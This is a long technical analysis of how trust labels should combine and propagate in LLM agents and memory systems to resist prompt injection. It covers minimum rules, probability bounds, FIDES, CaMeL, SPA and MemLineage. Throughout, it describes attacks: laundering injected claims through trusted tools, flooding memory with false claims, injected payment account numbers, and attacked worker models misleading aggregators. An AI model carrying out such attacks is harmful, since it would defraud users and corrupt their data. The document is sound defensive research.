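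An average lacks the grouping property, and an attacker could exploit that. If a system averaged trust levels, text combining a web page at level 2 with system instructions at level 5 would get 3.5. If the assistant then rewrote that text with the system instructions in view again, the result would get 4.25, which is higher than the owner's messages, even though the page's claims hadn't changed. Under the minimum rule, the text stays at level 2 no matter how many times the assistant rewrites it.

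Under the minimum rule, fifty copies of a web page get the same trust level as one, whereas naive Bayes counted a copied detector as new evidence. The minimum rule also gives no credit for independent agreement, so content drawn from ten independent level 2 pages that agree stays at level 2.

Each step gives its output a label no higher than that of its least trusted input, so no chain of steps can end with a higher label than its least trusted source. This holds whether the steps translate, summarise, encode or reformat the text, and however capable the model performing them is. *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that keep data from one query to the next, applies this rule to a model that reads outside text and has no tools. The model's summary of a low-integrity email is also labelled low-integrity, so an attacker cannot raise the text's trust label by passing it through the model.

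### What the rule guarantees

If an untrusted source could have influenced a piece of data, the data's label is no higher than the source's. This holds as long as the source was labeled correctly, the software recorded every dependency, and nobody raised a label along the way.

Like other provenance signals, the label doesn't show whether the data is true. It also gives no protection unless something checks it before the payment goes through.

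Missing dependencies are the weak point, because they make data look more trustworthy than it is. In Chinaei's definition, a call with no data among its ancestors gets level 5, the highest level. That makes sense if the call depends only on the operator's instructions. But if the software fails to record where an argument came from, the call looks the same and also gets level 5. A cautious firm would let only calls with a complete record qualify for level 5, and treat an unknown origin as untrusted.

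Fields can cause a subtler gap, because Chinaei's arrows lead from a field to its record, so the field has no ancestors. Suppose a web page determines which supplier the assistant looks up, and the assistant then pays the account number in that supplier's record. The payment uses only a database field, so it would get level 3, even though the choice of payee depended on the web page. An implementation could close the gap by also linking the field to the inputs of the lookup.

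Denning also describes implicit flows, in which data affects a result without being copied into it. If b is 1 before a program runs the instruction "if a = 0, set b to 0", anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the program skipped the assignment. In an explicit flow, the program passes on the data itself.

The assistant's decisions can create implicit flows too. Suppose a web page contains a warning that the supplier will stop deliveries unless the firm pays today. If the assistant pays at once and takes the amount and account number from the database, every argument is trusted, even though the page caused the payment. *SPA* covers such cases when they occur inside a plan with explicit conditions, because each step in a branch inherits the label of the condition that led to it. The technique goes back to the Data Mark Machine, an abstract computer proposed by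 Fenton and described by Denning. It kept a label for the program's current position as well as for its data.

### Why a model's output depends on its whole context

Software can follow these conditions in an ordinary program because the variables and branches are visible, but a language model has no such branches to inspect. It receives system instructions, requests, web pages and notes as a single sequence of text, and any part of that text can affect any word of the answer. A monitor that sees only the model's input and output can't determine which parts of the input affected the answer.

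*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore calls tracking labels through language models an open problem, and concludes that for now a model's output has to carry the labels of all its inputs. Sandhu had given the same advice for any program whose workings are unknown. Information could flow from everything such a program reads to everything it writes, so a secure system has to assume that all of these flows happen.

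More precise ways to identify which sources influenced an output can fail. Searching the output for text copied from the web page would find the account number, but it would miss a paraphrase, a translation or a decision that the page influenced. The software could also ask the model which sources it used, but an injected instruction might control the answer. Chinaei keeps language models out of the enforcement step for this reason.

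*APPA* applies the cautious assumption by keeping one running label for the agent's whole sequence of actions. Whenever the agent takes in something new, the label becomes the meet of its old value and the new item's label, so ordinary reading can lower the label but never raise it. With Chinaei's five levels, the label could fall at most four times, and in practice a single web page takes it straight to level 2.

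If the assistant reads a web page at nine in the morning, everything it later writes in the same context has level 2, even a reminder based only on the owner's calendar. This is the start of label creep, the gradual spread of restrictive labels through a system. The software may keep the page out of the context in which the reminder is written, but it must not assume that the model ignored a page that was in its context.

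### Singh's test of the cap

Singh uses a minimum at an earlier point, when a claim first enters memory. The memory system, Nous, gives each claim a reliability:

r = min(provenance, content)

The confidently worded false claims that scored 0.96 on content alone therefore get only 0.2 if they come from a web channel with a provenance value of 0.2.

Nous doesn't store claims as plain text. For each attribute, such as a supplier's account number, it keeps a probability for every candidate value and updates these with Bayes' rule. With one true value and one false value, a claim in favour of the false value changes the odds as follows:

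new odds of the false value = old odds × r / (1 − r)

At a reliability of 0.96, one claim multiplies the odds by 24. At 0.5 it changes nothing, and at 0.2 it divides them by 4.

Singh simulated an attacker who tries to overwrite a true value that four trusted observations support. The attacker sends between 1 and 50 false observations through a channel with a provenance value of 0.2. The table shows how often the false value won, with 400 trials for each entry:

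| How the memory decides | 1 false claim | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest claim wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of stored claims | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Reliability from wording only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reliability capped by provenance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The majority rule failed once the false claims outnumbered the four true ones, but the cap still blocked the attack with 50 false claims. When Singh gave the false claims the same trust as the true ones, the attack succeeded every time, so the protection came from the provenance values rather than the Bayesian method.

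The formula explains the result almost completely. At 0.2, each false claim counts against the value it asserts, so sending more of them weakens the attack. The 400 trials therefore confirm the arithmetic more than they test a defence. The formula also gives some reason to doubt the third row, because one claim at 0.96 can outweigh four genuine ones only if their reliability is below about 0.7. The genuine observations apparently sounded much less certain than the false one.

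Singh reports that the defence works for channels with a trust of up to 0.5, however many claims they carry, and fails above about 0.55. Between these values, the outcome depends on the number of claims. If the four genuine observations each have a reliability of 0.95, an attacker would need 59 false claims at a trust of 0.55 but only 30 at 0.6.

The limit of 0.5 also assumes only two candidate values. With n candidates, Singh's update spreads the remaining probability, 1 − r, over all the alternatives, so the break-even point is 1/n. At a trust of 0.2, a large enough flood would succeed once there were more than five candidates. An attacker might be able to add candidates by first claiming several different account numbers. Singh doesn't report a test of this.

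### How laundering defeats the cap

Singh then sent the same false claims through a trusted tool that had taken in data from the attacker. The tool had a high provenance value, so the cap no longer limited the claims' trust, and the attack succeeded in 100% of trials. When the claims kept the low value of their original source, the success rate went back to 0%.

Derived content therefore needs both the cap and the minimum rule. The cap sets a claim's trust when it enters the system from outside, and the minimum rule preserves that trust as other tools pass the claim on. Singh calls preserving the trust a requirement of the defence and considers it harder than setting it. Nous has no general way to preserve it. In the simulation, Singh knew which claims came from the attacker and assigned the low value directly.

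A small demonstration with a coding assistant showed the same pattern. The attacker posted a false claim on a web page that a software project had switched its database to MongoDB. An assistant that only stored and retrieved claims always repeated it, while one with the cap never did. After the claim passed through a trusted tool, the assistant with the cap also repeated it every time, unless the claim kept its low trust value.

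The cap also blocks true corrections. Singh reversed the roles and let a reliable source correct outdated information through a channel with a trust of 0.3. The memory gave the right value in 100% of cases without the cap, but in only 54% on average with it. Accuracy with the cap was 88% where few claims conflicted and 21% where there were many false claims.

Some of this loss comes from the update formula, not from the minimum. At a trust score of 0.3, a correct claim lowers the odds of the value it asserts, when ignoring the claim would have been enough. An attacker could in principle exploit this by repeating the true value through an untrusted channel to make the memory reject it. If there are two candidates and the software applies the formula literally, nine repetitions at 0.2 would outweigh four genuine observations with a reliability of 0.95. A memory that gave untrusted claims no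 weight would avoid this problem, but it would still ignore the true corrections.

All these figures come from synthetic tests. Singh assigned the correct trust value to every channel by hand, and the coding demonstration covered a single project. The success rates can't be compared with those of published memory attacks, because Singh's attacker only repeats a false fact, while the published attacks use triggers and chains of reasoning. The laundering result is still persuasive, because it depends only on the system labeling content by its most recent channel.

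### Strong models that repeat a weak model's error

Laundering would matter less if the model that writes the final answer could recognise bad material. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested whether it can, using a chain of language models. A worker model read a passage from a fictional story and answered a question about it, such as which of two people had designed something. It then reported its conclusion to an aggregator, which gives the final answer based on other models' reports. In some runs, an attacking model first tried to talk the worker into the wrong answer. The aggregator saw neither the attack nor the passage.

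The team used five aggregators from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, with 150 to 180 questions each:

| What the aggregator received | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|
| Report from an honest worker | 0 of 780 |
| Report from a worker under attack | 751 of 780 |
| The same report and the source passage | 0 of 780 |

The attacker fooled the worker in 757 cases, and the aggregator repeated the error in 751 of them. Error rates hardly differed between the weakest and strongest aggregators, ranging from 94.7% to 98.0%.

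We should expect a model that has only a false report to repeat it, because nothing in the report could have revealed the truth. The questions were also simple, with two possible answers and invented facts. But the firm could easily build the same chain, with an inexpensive model that reads the mail and a better one that decides what to pay. If its software labelled the final answer by the model that wrote it, a false account number would get the better model's high trust, whereas the minimum rule would limit it to the mail's lower trust.

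In the last row of the table, where the passage was available, every aggregator gave the right answer every time, although the false report was still in its context. The minimum rule is so cautious that it would give all 780 of these correct answers the same low label as the 751 wrong ones, because the report could have influenced them.

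## Is the minimum still conservative when trust is a probability?

Wang and Mannby's 780 correct answers show that the minimum rule can be too cautious. When the trust values are probabilities, it can also be too lenient.

Suppose the assistant calculates an invoice total from five price records, each with a trust score of 0.95. If the score is the probability that a record is sound, meaning nobody has tampered with it, the minimum rule also gives the total a score of 0.95. But the total is sound only if all five records are, which is usually less likely than any one of them being sound.

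Ordered labels don't have this problem. Level 3 means that no source below level 3 could have influenced the data. If that is true of twenty sources, it is also true of a text based on all twenty. Adding more sources of the same level leaves the label correct because it doesn't express the probability that one of them is bad.

### The Fréchet bounds

Let source A be sound with probability p and source B with probability q. Whenever both are sound, A is sound and B is sound, so the joint probability can't exceed either value:

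P(both sound) ≤ min(p, q)

The lower limit comes from counting failures. The probability that at least one source is unsound is at most (1 − p) + (1 − q), because this sum counts joint failures twice. Therefore:

P(both sound) ≥ 1 − (1 − p) − (1 − q) = p + q − 1

If p + q − 1 is negative, the limit is 0. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, and they hold however the sources depend on each other. For n sources they become:

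max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all sound) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

If the sources are independent, the joint probability is the product of the separate ones:

| Sources | Minimum | Product | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 20 at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 20 at 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.980 |

The minimum is thus the most favourable value the inputs allow. It is right only if the weakest source fails whenever any other source does. That could happen if all the records are in one database and an attacker who steals the password changes all of them. The lower bound is also possible. If an attacker always corrupts exactly one of 20 records, chosen at random, each record is sound with a probability of 0.95, but the probability that all 20 are sound is zero.

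The choice of rule can determine whether a payment is approved. The firm's earlier threshold for invoices was a trust of 0.995, or a 0.5% probability of attack. A payment that depends on 20 records, each with a trust of 0.999, passes under the minimum rule. But if the records are independent, the probability that somebody has tampered with at least one of them is about 2%, four times the limit. The last row also shows that when the individual risks are small, the lower bound is only slightly below the trust calculated by assuming independence. The firm can add up the risks of its sources, and it will never underestimate the combined risk.

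Averages are even less conservative than the minimum. If a payment needs both a database record at 0.95 and a web page at 0.15, the joint probability is between 0.10 and 0.15, so it can't be the arithmetic mean of 0.55. Every power mean is at least as high as the lowest input, so even the strictest one gives the top of the possible range.

### Minimum, product and lower bound as t-norms

The three rules in the table belong to a family called t-norms, short for triangular norms. A t-norm is a graded version of "and". It combines two values between 0 and 1 into one, under four conditions:

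- The order of the values doesn't matter.
- Their grouping doesn't matter.
- Raising one value never lowers the result.
- Combining a value with 1 leaves it unchanged: T(a, 1) = a.

The arithmetic mean is not a t-norm, because a t-norm must return 0.4 when it combines 0.4 and 1, and the mean returns 0.7. The lower-bound rule, max(0, a + b − 1), is called the Łukasiewicz t-norm.

The last two conditions imply that no t-norm can exceed the minimum. Since b is at most 1, T(a, b) ≤ T(a, 1) = a, and likewise T(a, b) ≤ b. The minimum is therefore the least cautious t-norm. Other t-norms can give a score lower than any possible probability that both sources are sound. The smallest t-norm gives 0 unless one of the values is 1, so it gives 0 for two sources at 0.95, even though the probability that both are sound is at least 0.9.

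### Counting the same evidence twice

The best mathematical argument for the minimum is that it doesn't change when the same evidence appears twice. This property, T(a, a) = a, is called idempotence, and no other t-norm has it. To see why, suppose a t-norm T is idempotent and a ≤ b. Raising the second input from a to b can't lower the result, so T(a, b) ≥ T(a, a) = a. The result also can't exceed a, as shown above, so it must equal a, the minimum of the two values.

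Idempotence is useful in a provenance graph, where two pieces of data often share an ancestor. Suppose the assistant copies an account number from a record with a trust of 0.9 into a summary and a reminder, then uses both to prepare a payment. If it copies correctly, the number in the payment is sound whenever the record is, so its trust should be 0.9, which is what the minimum gives. Multiplying the trust of the two texts gives 0.81, and the lower-bound rule gives 0.80, because both rules count the record's risk twice.

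These errors grow when an agent rereads its own notes. If the assistant updates a note every day using the previous version and the same record, the product falls to 0.04 after 30 updates, and the lower-bound rule's score reaches 0 after nine.

The software can avoid double counting by storing the set of original sources with each text and counting each source once. The payment above then has a single source and a trust of 0.9 under all three rules. This takes more storage than one running number, and it fails if two entries in the set have the same origin and the software doesn't detect it. The minimum needs no such record, but it gives the same score to one source listed 20 times as to 20 equally trusted sources that could each fail.

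### When one source is enough

So far, the conclusion has needed all its sources. Now suppose the firm wants to know whether a delivery arrived. It has a signed delivery note and a recording from the warehouse camera, and either is enough if it is genuine. An item that isn't genuine proves nothing either way. If each is genuine with a probability of 0.7 and they are independent, noisy-OR gives the probability that at least one is genuine:

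1 − (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.7) = 0.91

If the second item is a copy of the first, the probability stays at 0.7. If one item copied the other with probability c, the result is 0.91 − 0.21c, or about 0.81 for c = 0.5.

The Fréchet bounds for "at least one" run from the higher of the two probabilities to their sum, with a maximum of 1:

| | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible value | 0.70 | 0.70 |
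| Value if independent | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Highest possible value | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Minimum rule | 0.70 | 0.20 |

In the right-hand column, the minimum is far below the lowest possible value, because adding weak evidence can't make good evidence worse. The minimum is therefore too optimistic when all sources are necessary and too pessimistic when one is enough.

Agreement between sources can be stronger evidence than this formula implies. Suppose two independent sources are each right with probability 0.7, and both name the same account number. Both are right with probability 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.09. If wrong sources always name the same number, perhaps because one attacker planted it in both places, the number is right with probability 0.49 / 0.58, or 84%. If the errors are typing mistakes, two sources will rarely make the same one, so a matching number is almost certainly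 right.

An attacker can exploit any rule that rewards agreement. One person can put up fifty web pages, and if each had a trust of only 0.2 and the software treated them as independent, their combined trust would be 0.99999. The firm therefore needs evidence of independence that the attacker can't produce, such as signatures from organisations that don't share their data. Under the minimum rule, agreement doesn't raise the combined trust, whether it is genuine or not.

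### Provenance semirings

Many conclusions combine both cases. Suppose the firm can confirm an account number either from a database record x together with an employee's note y, or from a letter z alone. Database researchers write this as:

xy + z

Multiplication combines sources that are needed together, and addition combines alternatives. A semiring is a set of values with two such operations that follow the usual rules of arithmetic, including x(y + z) = xy + xz, though it need not have subtraction or division. With a provenance semiring, the software stores the expression once and can evaluate it with different operations for different purposes.

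With x = 0.9, y = 0.6 and z = 0.55, the results are:

| What the result means | "All needed" | "Any suffices" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust of the weakest source in the best route | Minimum | Maximum | 0.60 |
| Probability that the best single route is sound, if its sources are independent | Product | Maximum | 0.55 |

The two rules also rank the routes differently. Under the minimum, the record and note score 0.60, above the letter's 0.55. But if the record and note are independent, the probability that both are sound is only 0.54, so the letter is slightly better. A minimum over all three sources would give 0.55 without accounting for the firm's two routes.

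*Evidential-Based Higher-Order Set Argumentation Framework* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a model of arguments that attack or support each other. In one version, a joint attack by several arguments is as strong as the weakest of them. When there are several separate attacks, the strongest one limits how acceptable the target is.

The table leaves out noisy-OR because it doesn't obey the rules of a semiring. Suppose we need a record with trust 0.9 and at least one of two notes, each with trust 0.7. The expression x(y + z) gives the correct answer, 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.82. The equivalent expression xy + xz gives 1 − (1 − 0.63)² = 0.86, which is too high because it counts the record as two independent records.

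Graded versions of "or" follow the same conditions as t-norms, except that combining a value with 0, rather than 1, leaves it unchanged. Among them, only the maximum satisfies x(y + z) = xy + xz with any t-norm. Software that passes on a single running number must therefore either use the maximum for alternatives, which gives no credit for agreement, or accept results that depend on how the expression is written. To credit agreement correctly, it has to keep the whole expression and calculate the probability from the original sources.

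### The minimum as a default for safety

In *Position* (July 2026), Gilda and Gilda argue that the minimum is the right default for safety-critical evaluations of language models. They object to averaging because it can hide a serious weakness. In their example, a model scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factuality, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. The mean is 0.79, which looks good, while the minimum of 0.41 shows the weakness in factuality. They prefer the minimum for safety because overestimating a model's reliability does more harm than underestimating it.

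This reason is good, but for probabilities it supports the lower bound more than the minimum. Gilda and Gilda correctly call the minimum the conservative endpoint of a family of averages. They also argue that idempotence makes it the conservative endpoint for any dimensions that depend on each other in series, but the minimum is the only idempotent t-norm, and it is the most permissive one.

Gilda and Gilda's own earlier paper, *Structured Abductive-Deductive-Inductive Reasoning for LLMs via Algebraic Invariants* (April 2026), doesn't require the minimum either. They require only that a conclusion be no more reliable than its weakest premise, and they acknowledge that the product also meets this condition. One of their examples is a three-step argument with reliabilities of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.40, which gets 0.40 under the minimum. If these numbers are the probabilities that each step is right,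 the probability that all three are right is between 0.20 and 0.40. If each number is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, the probability that all three are right is the product, about 0.32.

The minimum is easier to defend as a test of whether every dimension is good enough. The lowest score reaches a threshold exactly when all the scores do, so an agent fails the test if any one score is below the threshold. The scores don't need to be probabilities, but they must be comparable.

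### The evidence for the position

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of using a language model to check reasoning. The checker either judged a whole answer at once, or judged each step and rejected the answer if any step was wrong. The team collected 1,002 step-by-step answers from language models and had people label each step. Checking by step was better for all four models. For GPT-3, the F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, rose from 36 to 72 out of 100. The July paper credits this work with showing that the least confident step in a model's reasoning predicts failure better than any average, but the experiments did not test this.

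This supports checking every step, but it doesn't compare the lowest confidence with an average. An answer's reasoning also counted as correct only if every step was correct, so one bad step made it wrong by definition.

The same data suggest that the minimum can be too optimistic as an estimate. The answers had about two factual steps each, and the Wikipedia passages that the team retrieved fully supported 43.8% of these steps. For two steps with that rate, the minimum is 43.8% and the product is 19%. All the factual steps had full support in 22.7% of the answers, which is much closer to the product. The comparison is rough because the answers varied in length.

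Gilda and Gilda tested their position on HELM, Stanford University's public rankings of language models. In a ranking of 22 models on five benchmarks, switching from the mean to the minimum moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to twelfth place, because it scored only 0.28 on hard mathematics problems. In another ranking, of 54 models on ten tests, the top five by mean and the top five by minimum had no models in common.

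That second result is less persuasive than it looks. The paper's weakest result there is a translation test, with a BLEU score of 0.26. BLEU measures how much of a translation's wording matches a reference translation, so a good translation in different words can score low, and 0.26 doesn't mean that 26% of the translations were right. If BLEU is the lowest score for all the leading models, the minimum ranks them by that test and ignores the other nine. The mean also mixes different scales, but no single test can decide its whole ranking.

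The paper also caps scores by type of evidence, limiting a language model's verdict to 0.70. It bases this limit partly on a finding that models' written reasoning is 25% to 39% faithful to how they reach their answers. The April paper derives a limit of 0.39 from the same finding and describes its other caps as uncalibrated defaults. When such a cap is the lowest value, the result reflects a policy choice and can't serve as a probability.

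### Choosing and disclosing the rule

Gilda and Gilda recommend the minimum for serial dimensions, where failure in one undermines another, as when a coherent text states something false. Dimensions are parallel if they measure different aspects that fail independently, such as performance in English and Spanish. For these, Gilda and Gilda recommend a probabilistic combination that gives credit for redundant evidence.

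This distinction conflates whether the failures are independent with whether one success is enough. Suppose a model handles English requests correctly with probability 0.9 and Spanish ones with probability 0.4, independently. Noisy-OR gives 0.94, the probability that, given one request in each language, the model handles at least one correctly. A firm that needs both answers to be correct should use the product, 0.36.

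The April paper accepts that a single minimum over very different kinds of evidence is unsound, so it groups the evidence by role, combines each group in its own way and takes the minimum across the groups. It combines quality reviews with noisy-OR, which may be reasonable if the reviews are independent but contradicts the paper's claim that the result never exceeds the weakest piece of evidence. For example, two reviews at 0.5 and 0.6 combine to 0.8.

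More generally, the July paper recommends that evaluators disclose how they combined the scores. It proposes a number, ρ, to measure how pessimistic a rule is. It applies to rules that sort the scores and give each rank a fixed weight, with ρ = 1 for the minimum, 0.5 for the mean and 0 for the maximum. Disclosure is useful whichever rule is right, because readers can then recalculate the result. But ρ alone is not enough, since different weights can have the same ρ. For the four scores in the paper's example, the mean is 0.79, the median is 0.90 and the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores is 0.68, yet all three rules have ρ = 0.5. Evaluators would have to publish the weights themselves, along with what each score measures and whether the conclusion needs all of the scores.

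## What does the minimum rule cost, and how can trust be raised again?

The main drawback of the minimum rule is label creep, the spread of low labels until most of a system's data carries them. The problem is much older than language models. The high-water mark, an early rule for secrecy, raises a file's label to the highest level of anything that goes into the file. Suppose everyone in an office shares one spelling dictionary, and an employee who is writing a secret report adds a word to it. The dictionary is now secret, even if the word is harmless. Colleagues without clearance can no longer open it, and any letter that a cleared colleague checks against it becomes secret too. Biba's low-water mark spreads labels in the same way, but it lowers trust instead of raising secrecy.

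### One web page and an unpaid bill

At 9 a.m., the owner asks the assistant for a printing shop's opening hours. The assistant opens the shop's web page, and its context drops to level 2. At 3 p.m., in the same conversation, she asks it to pay the electricity bill. The account number and amount come from the firm's records, but the shop's page is still in the context, so the payment has level 2 and the system blocks it.

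Starting a new conversation for each task would remove the page from the context. But the notes the assistant saved after reading the page also have level 2, so retrieving them lowers the next conversation's trust level.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, measured this drawback in AgentDojo, the simulated environment for testing agents. They gave a basic agent labels that spread to everything it wrote afterwards, and blocked risky actions once the context was untrusted. Even with no attacker present, the share of tasks the agent completed with GPT-4o fell from 84% to 42%, averaged across four kinds of work. Singh's memory system had a similar problem when its cap on untrusted claims kept out true corrections.

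### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, hides untrusted text from the planner, the model that chooses the next action. Each piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. FIDES applies the minimum rule to each label separately. The planner's context also has both labels. Its integrity label starts as trusted because the context at first contains only the operator's instructions and the user's request.

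Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send the shop's opening hours to a colleague. FIDES then works like this:

1. The assistant calls the browsing tool, which returns the page with its labels.
2. FIDES compares these labels with the context's. The page's text is untrusted and would lower the context, so FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only a name, such as #page_0.
3. The planner passes this name to a second model, which has no tools, and asks for the opening hours. The answer goes into another untrusted variable, #answer_0.
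4. The planner, which has read neither text, calls the messaging tool with the colleague's address and #answer_0.
5. FIDES puts the stored text in place of the name and checks the call against the tool's policy. The decision to send and the address are trusted, while the message is not. A policy can accept that combination.

If the page contains a hidden instruction, the second model may follow it and write a false answer, but it cannot send anything or choose another recipient. The planner's context also stays trusted, so the assistant can pay the electricity bill at three o'clock.

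Sometimes the next step depends on the text's content, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. If the planner reads the variable directly, its context becomes untrusted, just as it would without FIDES. FIDES can therefore restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list. The label records this restriction, and a policy can allow a risky action based on the answer because a yes or no has no room for a hidden instruction. Costa and colleagues did not test this feature because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it.

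CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates the two models more strictly. As *SPA* describes it, one model turns the user's request into program code, and a second model reads untrusted text but cannot change the code. Each value carries a record of its origin and permitted recipients, which each tool's policy can check. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, the main difference from FIDES is that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return.

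### What FIDES prevented and what it cost

The attacker in Costa and colleagues' test knew which tools the agent had and hid instructions in its data telling it to use them. After the team removed cases that AgentDojo had misjudged, 152 attacks had succeeded against the basic agent. Without policy checks, 21 succeeded against FIDES, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and then acting on it. With the checks, none succeeded against either agent. However, the labels were better than a firm's would be, because the team marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a firm has to label its data without knowing where the attacks are.

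The next table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed with GPT-4o when nobody attacked it:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

FIDES averaged 50%, so it recovered only about a fifth of what the basic agent had lost to the labels. It did worse than the basic agent on travel tasks, where GPT-4o struggled with FIDES's variables. The basic agent lost nothing on these tasks because many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaks.

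Better models reduce this part of the loss. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are old now, so a current one would probably handle the variables even better.

A better model can't remove the rest of the loss. In 44% of the banking tasks, the next step depends on the data, as when the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Opening the file makes the context untrusted, and FIDES then blocks the payment, as Costa and colleagues intended. In another task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden in variables, so GPT-4o relied on the amounts. It changed the password because a large one looked suspicious, and AgentDojo counted this as a success.

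### When the task needs the untrusted data

Isolation protects the choice of action, but the fraudulent mail about the supplier's bank account changes an argument of the action, the account number. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to pay the paper supplier using the bank details in the supplier's latest mail. The planner passes the account number along in a variable without reading the mail, and the decision to pay is trusted because it came from the owner. The policies in the AgentDojo test did not require arguments to be trusted, so they would probably have allowed this payment. A policy that did require it would block the payment, but it would also block every payment to a genuine new account.

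*SPA* applies the stricter policy, and its opening example closely resembles the firm's problem. An agent stores an invoice containing an attacker's account number on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. SPA writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and the planner receives only a description of the stored invoice. The invoice still has its low label on Tuesday, so SPA rejects a plan that would use its account number for a payment.

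These checks reduced the attack success rate to zero in AgentDojo and to 0.2% in an extended version with several linked requests. They also reduced task completion from 53.0% to 29.0% in AgentDojo and from 62.5% to 35.3% in the extended version. Task completion fell mainly because plans passed untrusted tool output to actions that required more trust. SPA's planner never reads untrusted text, so hiding that text from it can't prevent this loss.

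### MemLineage: passing on the label only along strong links

Perhaps a new text shouldn't inherit the label of an untrusted source that had hardly any influence on it. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) applies this idea to an agent's memory. The software signs each entry, so nobody can change its label unnoticed, and records the entry's parents, which are the earlier entries that were in the model's context when the agent wrote it. Each link from a parent has a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates how strongly the parent influenced the new entry.

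Trust has four levels, and here a higher number means less trust. Level 0 is trusted content, 1 and 2 are trusted and untrusted derived content, and 3 is content from outside. With a threshold τ (tau), the rule is:

level of entry = highest level among parents whose weight is above τ

This is the minimum rule with the weakly linked parents left out. If no parent's weight is above τ, the entry counts as trusted.

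The simplest option is to give every parent a weight of 1, which reproduces the ordinary minimum rule. A second language model can instead estimate each parent's influence. Ouyang and Hou also describe a method based on the model's internal attention, but they report no results for it.

The main test of MemLineage used three scripted attacks and no language model. In one attack, the agent itself summarises hostile text and stores the summary. All three attacks succeeded without a defence. Checking signatures stopped one, but not the summary attack, because the agent had signed the summary. MemLineage stopped all three. Every link had a weight of 1, so the result supports the minimum rule but not the weighting.

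The tests with real models were small. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex sent an email that the attacker wanted in 5 of 20 trials. With MemLineage it sent none, but the 95% confidence interval still reaches 16%.

### Why long chains need a lower threshold

To study the weights, Ouyang and Hou replaced the judge with a script in which its confidence falls at each step of a chain of summaries:

weight of step K = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

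The low label reaches the end of the chain only if every weight along the way is above τ. The last weight is the smallest, so it sets the limit:

| Steps in the chain | Last weight | Highest tested threshold that kept the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.216 | 0.10 |

Ouyang and Hou conclude that a chain of five steps needs a threshold of at most 0.10, whereas a test of one step would suggest 0.30. But their formula gives higher limits: the label survives one step at any threshold below 0.90, and five steps at any threshold below 0.216. Their 0.10 is the highest of the seven thresholds they tested that works for five steps. The highest that works for three steps is 0.30, and for one step it is 0.50.

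Longer chains do need a lower threshold, because they have more links that can fail. If the judge scores each link above the threshold 95% of the time, independently of the others, the label persists through one step in 95% of cases but through five steps in only 77%. Real weights may not fall as the script assumes, however, because each weight compares an entry with its direct parent, and the fifth summary may follow the fourth as closely as the first followed the web page.

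An attacker needs only one failure. Ouyang and Hou set the threshold at 0.30 and gave an untrusted parent a weight of 0.20, and the harmful action went ahead. It also went ahead when the agent stored an entry without recording its parent.

They propose stricter settings that stop both attacks. One sets the threshold to zero, so that any recorded parent with a positive weight passes on its label. This is close to the minimum rule. Another blocks sensitive actions based on entries without parents. It would also block acting on an instruction the user had stored herself, unless she confirmed it.

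### Checking each argument separately

MemLineage has another way to reduce label creep without weights. For each sensitive argument, a policy lists the sources that may supply it. For instance, the recipient of a transfer might have to come from a trusted bill or a new request by the user. If the agent proposes a recipient from an untrusted source, the software replaces it with one from a trusted record, or blocks the call if there is no such record.

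Ouyang and Hou compared checking an action's arguments with blocking any sensitive action whose context contained untrusted text. In 13 scripted cases with mixed contexts, blocking stopped all 13 actions. Checking the arguments kept out all 13 of the attacker's values and still let nine of the actions the user wanted go through.

Under such a policy, the assistant could pay the electricity bill no matter which web pages it had read, because the account number and amount come from the firm's records. Implicit flows remain a problem, since a web page could still cause the assistant to pay a genuine bill too early or twice.

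### What would an influence of 5% permit?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests going further and recording degrees of influence in the label. For example, a label might show that 5% of a text's information came from a web page. The paper lists possible ways to estimate influence, such as removing or altering a source and observing how the agent's actions change, or tracing the source's effect inside the model. It presents these as directions for research and reports no tests.

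Suppose a payment order has such a label, which attributes 5% to a web page. Whether the assistant may pay depends on what the percentage measures. If it measures the share of the text, a 400-character order with a 20-character account number from the page would get this label. That account number determines where all the money goes, so a low percentage of this kind doesn't justify allowing the payment.

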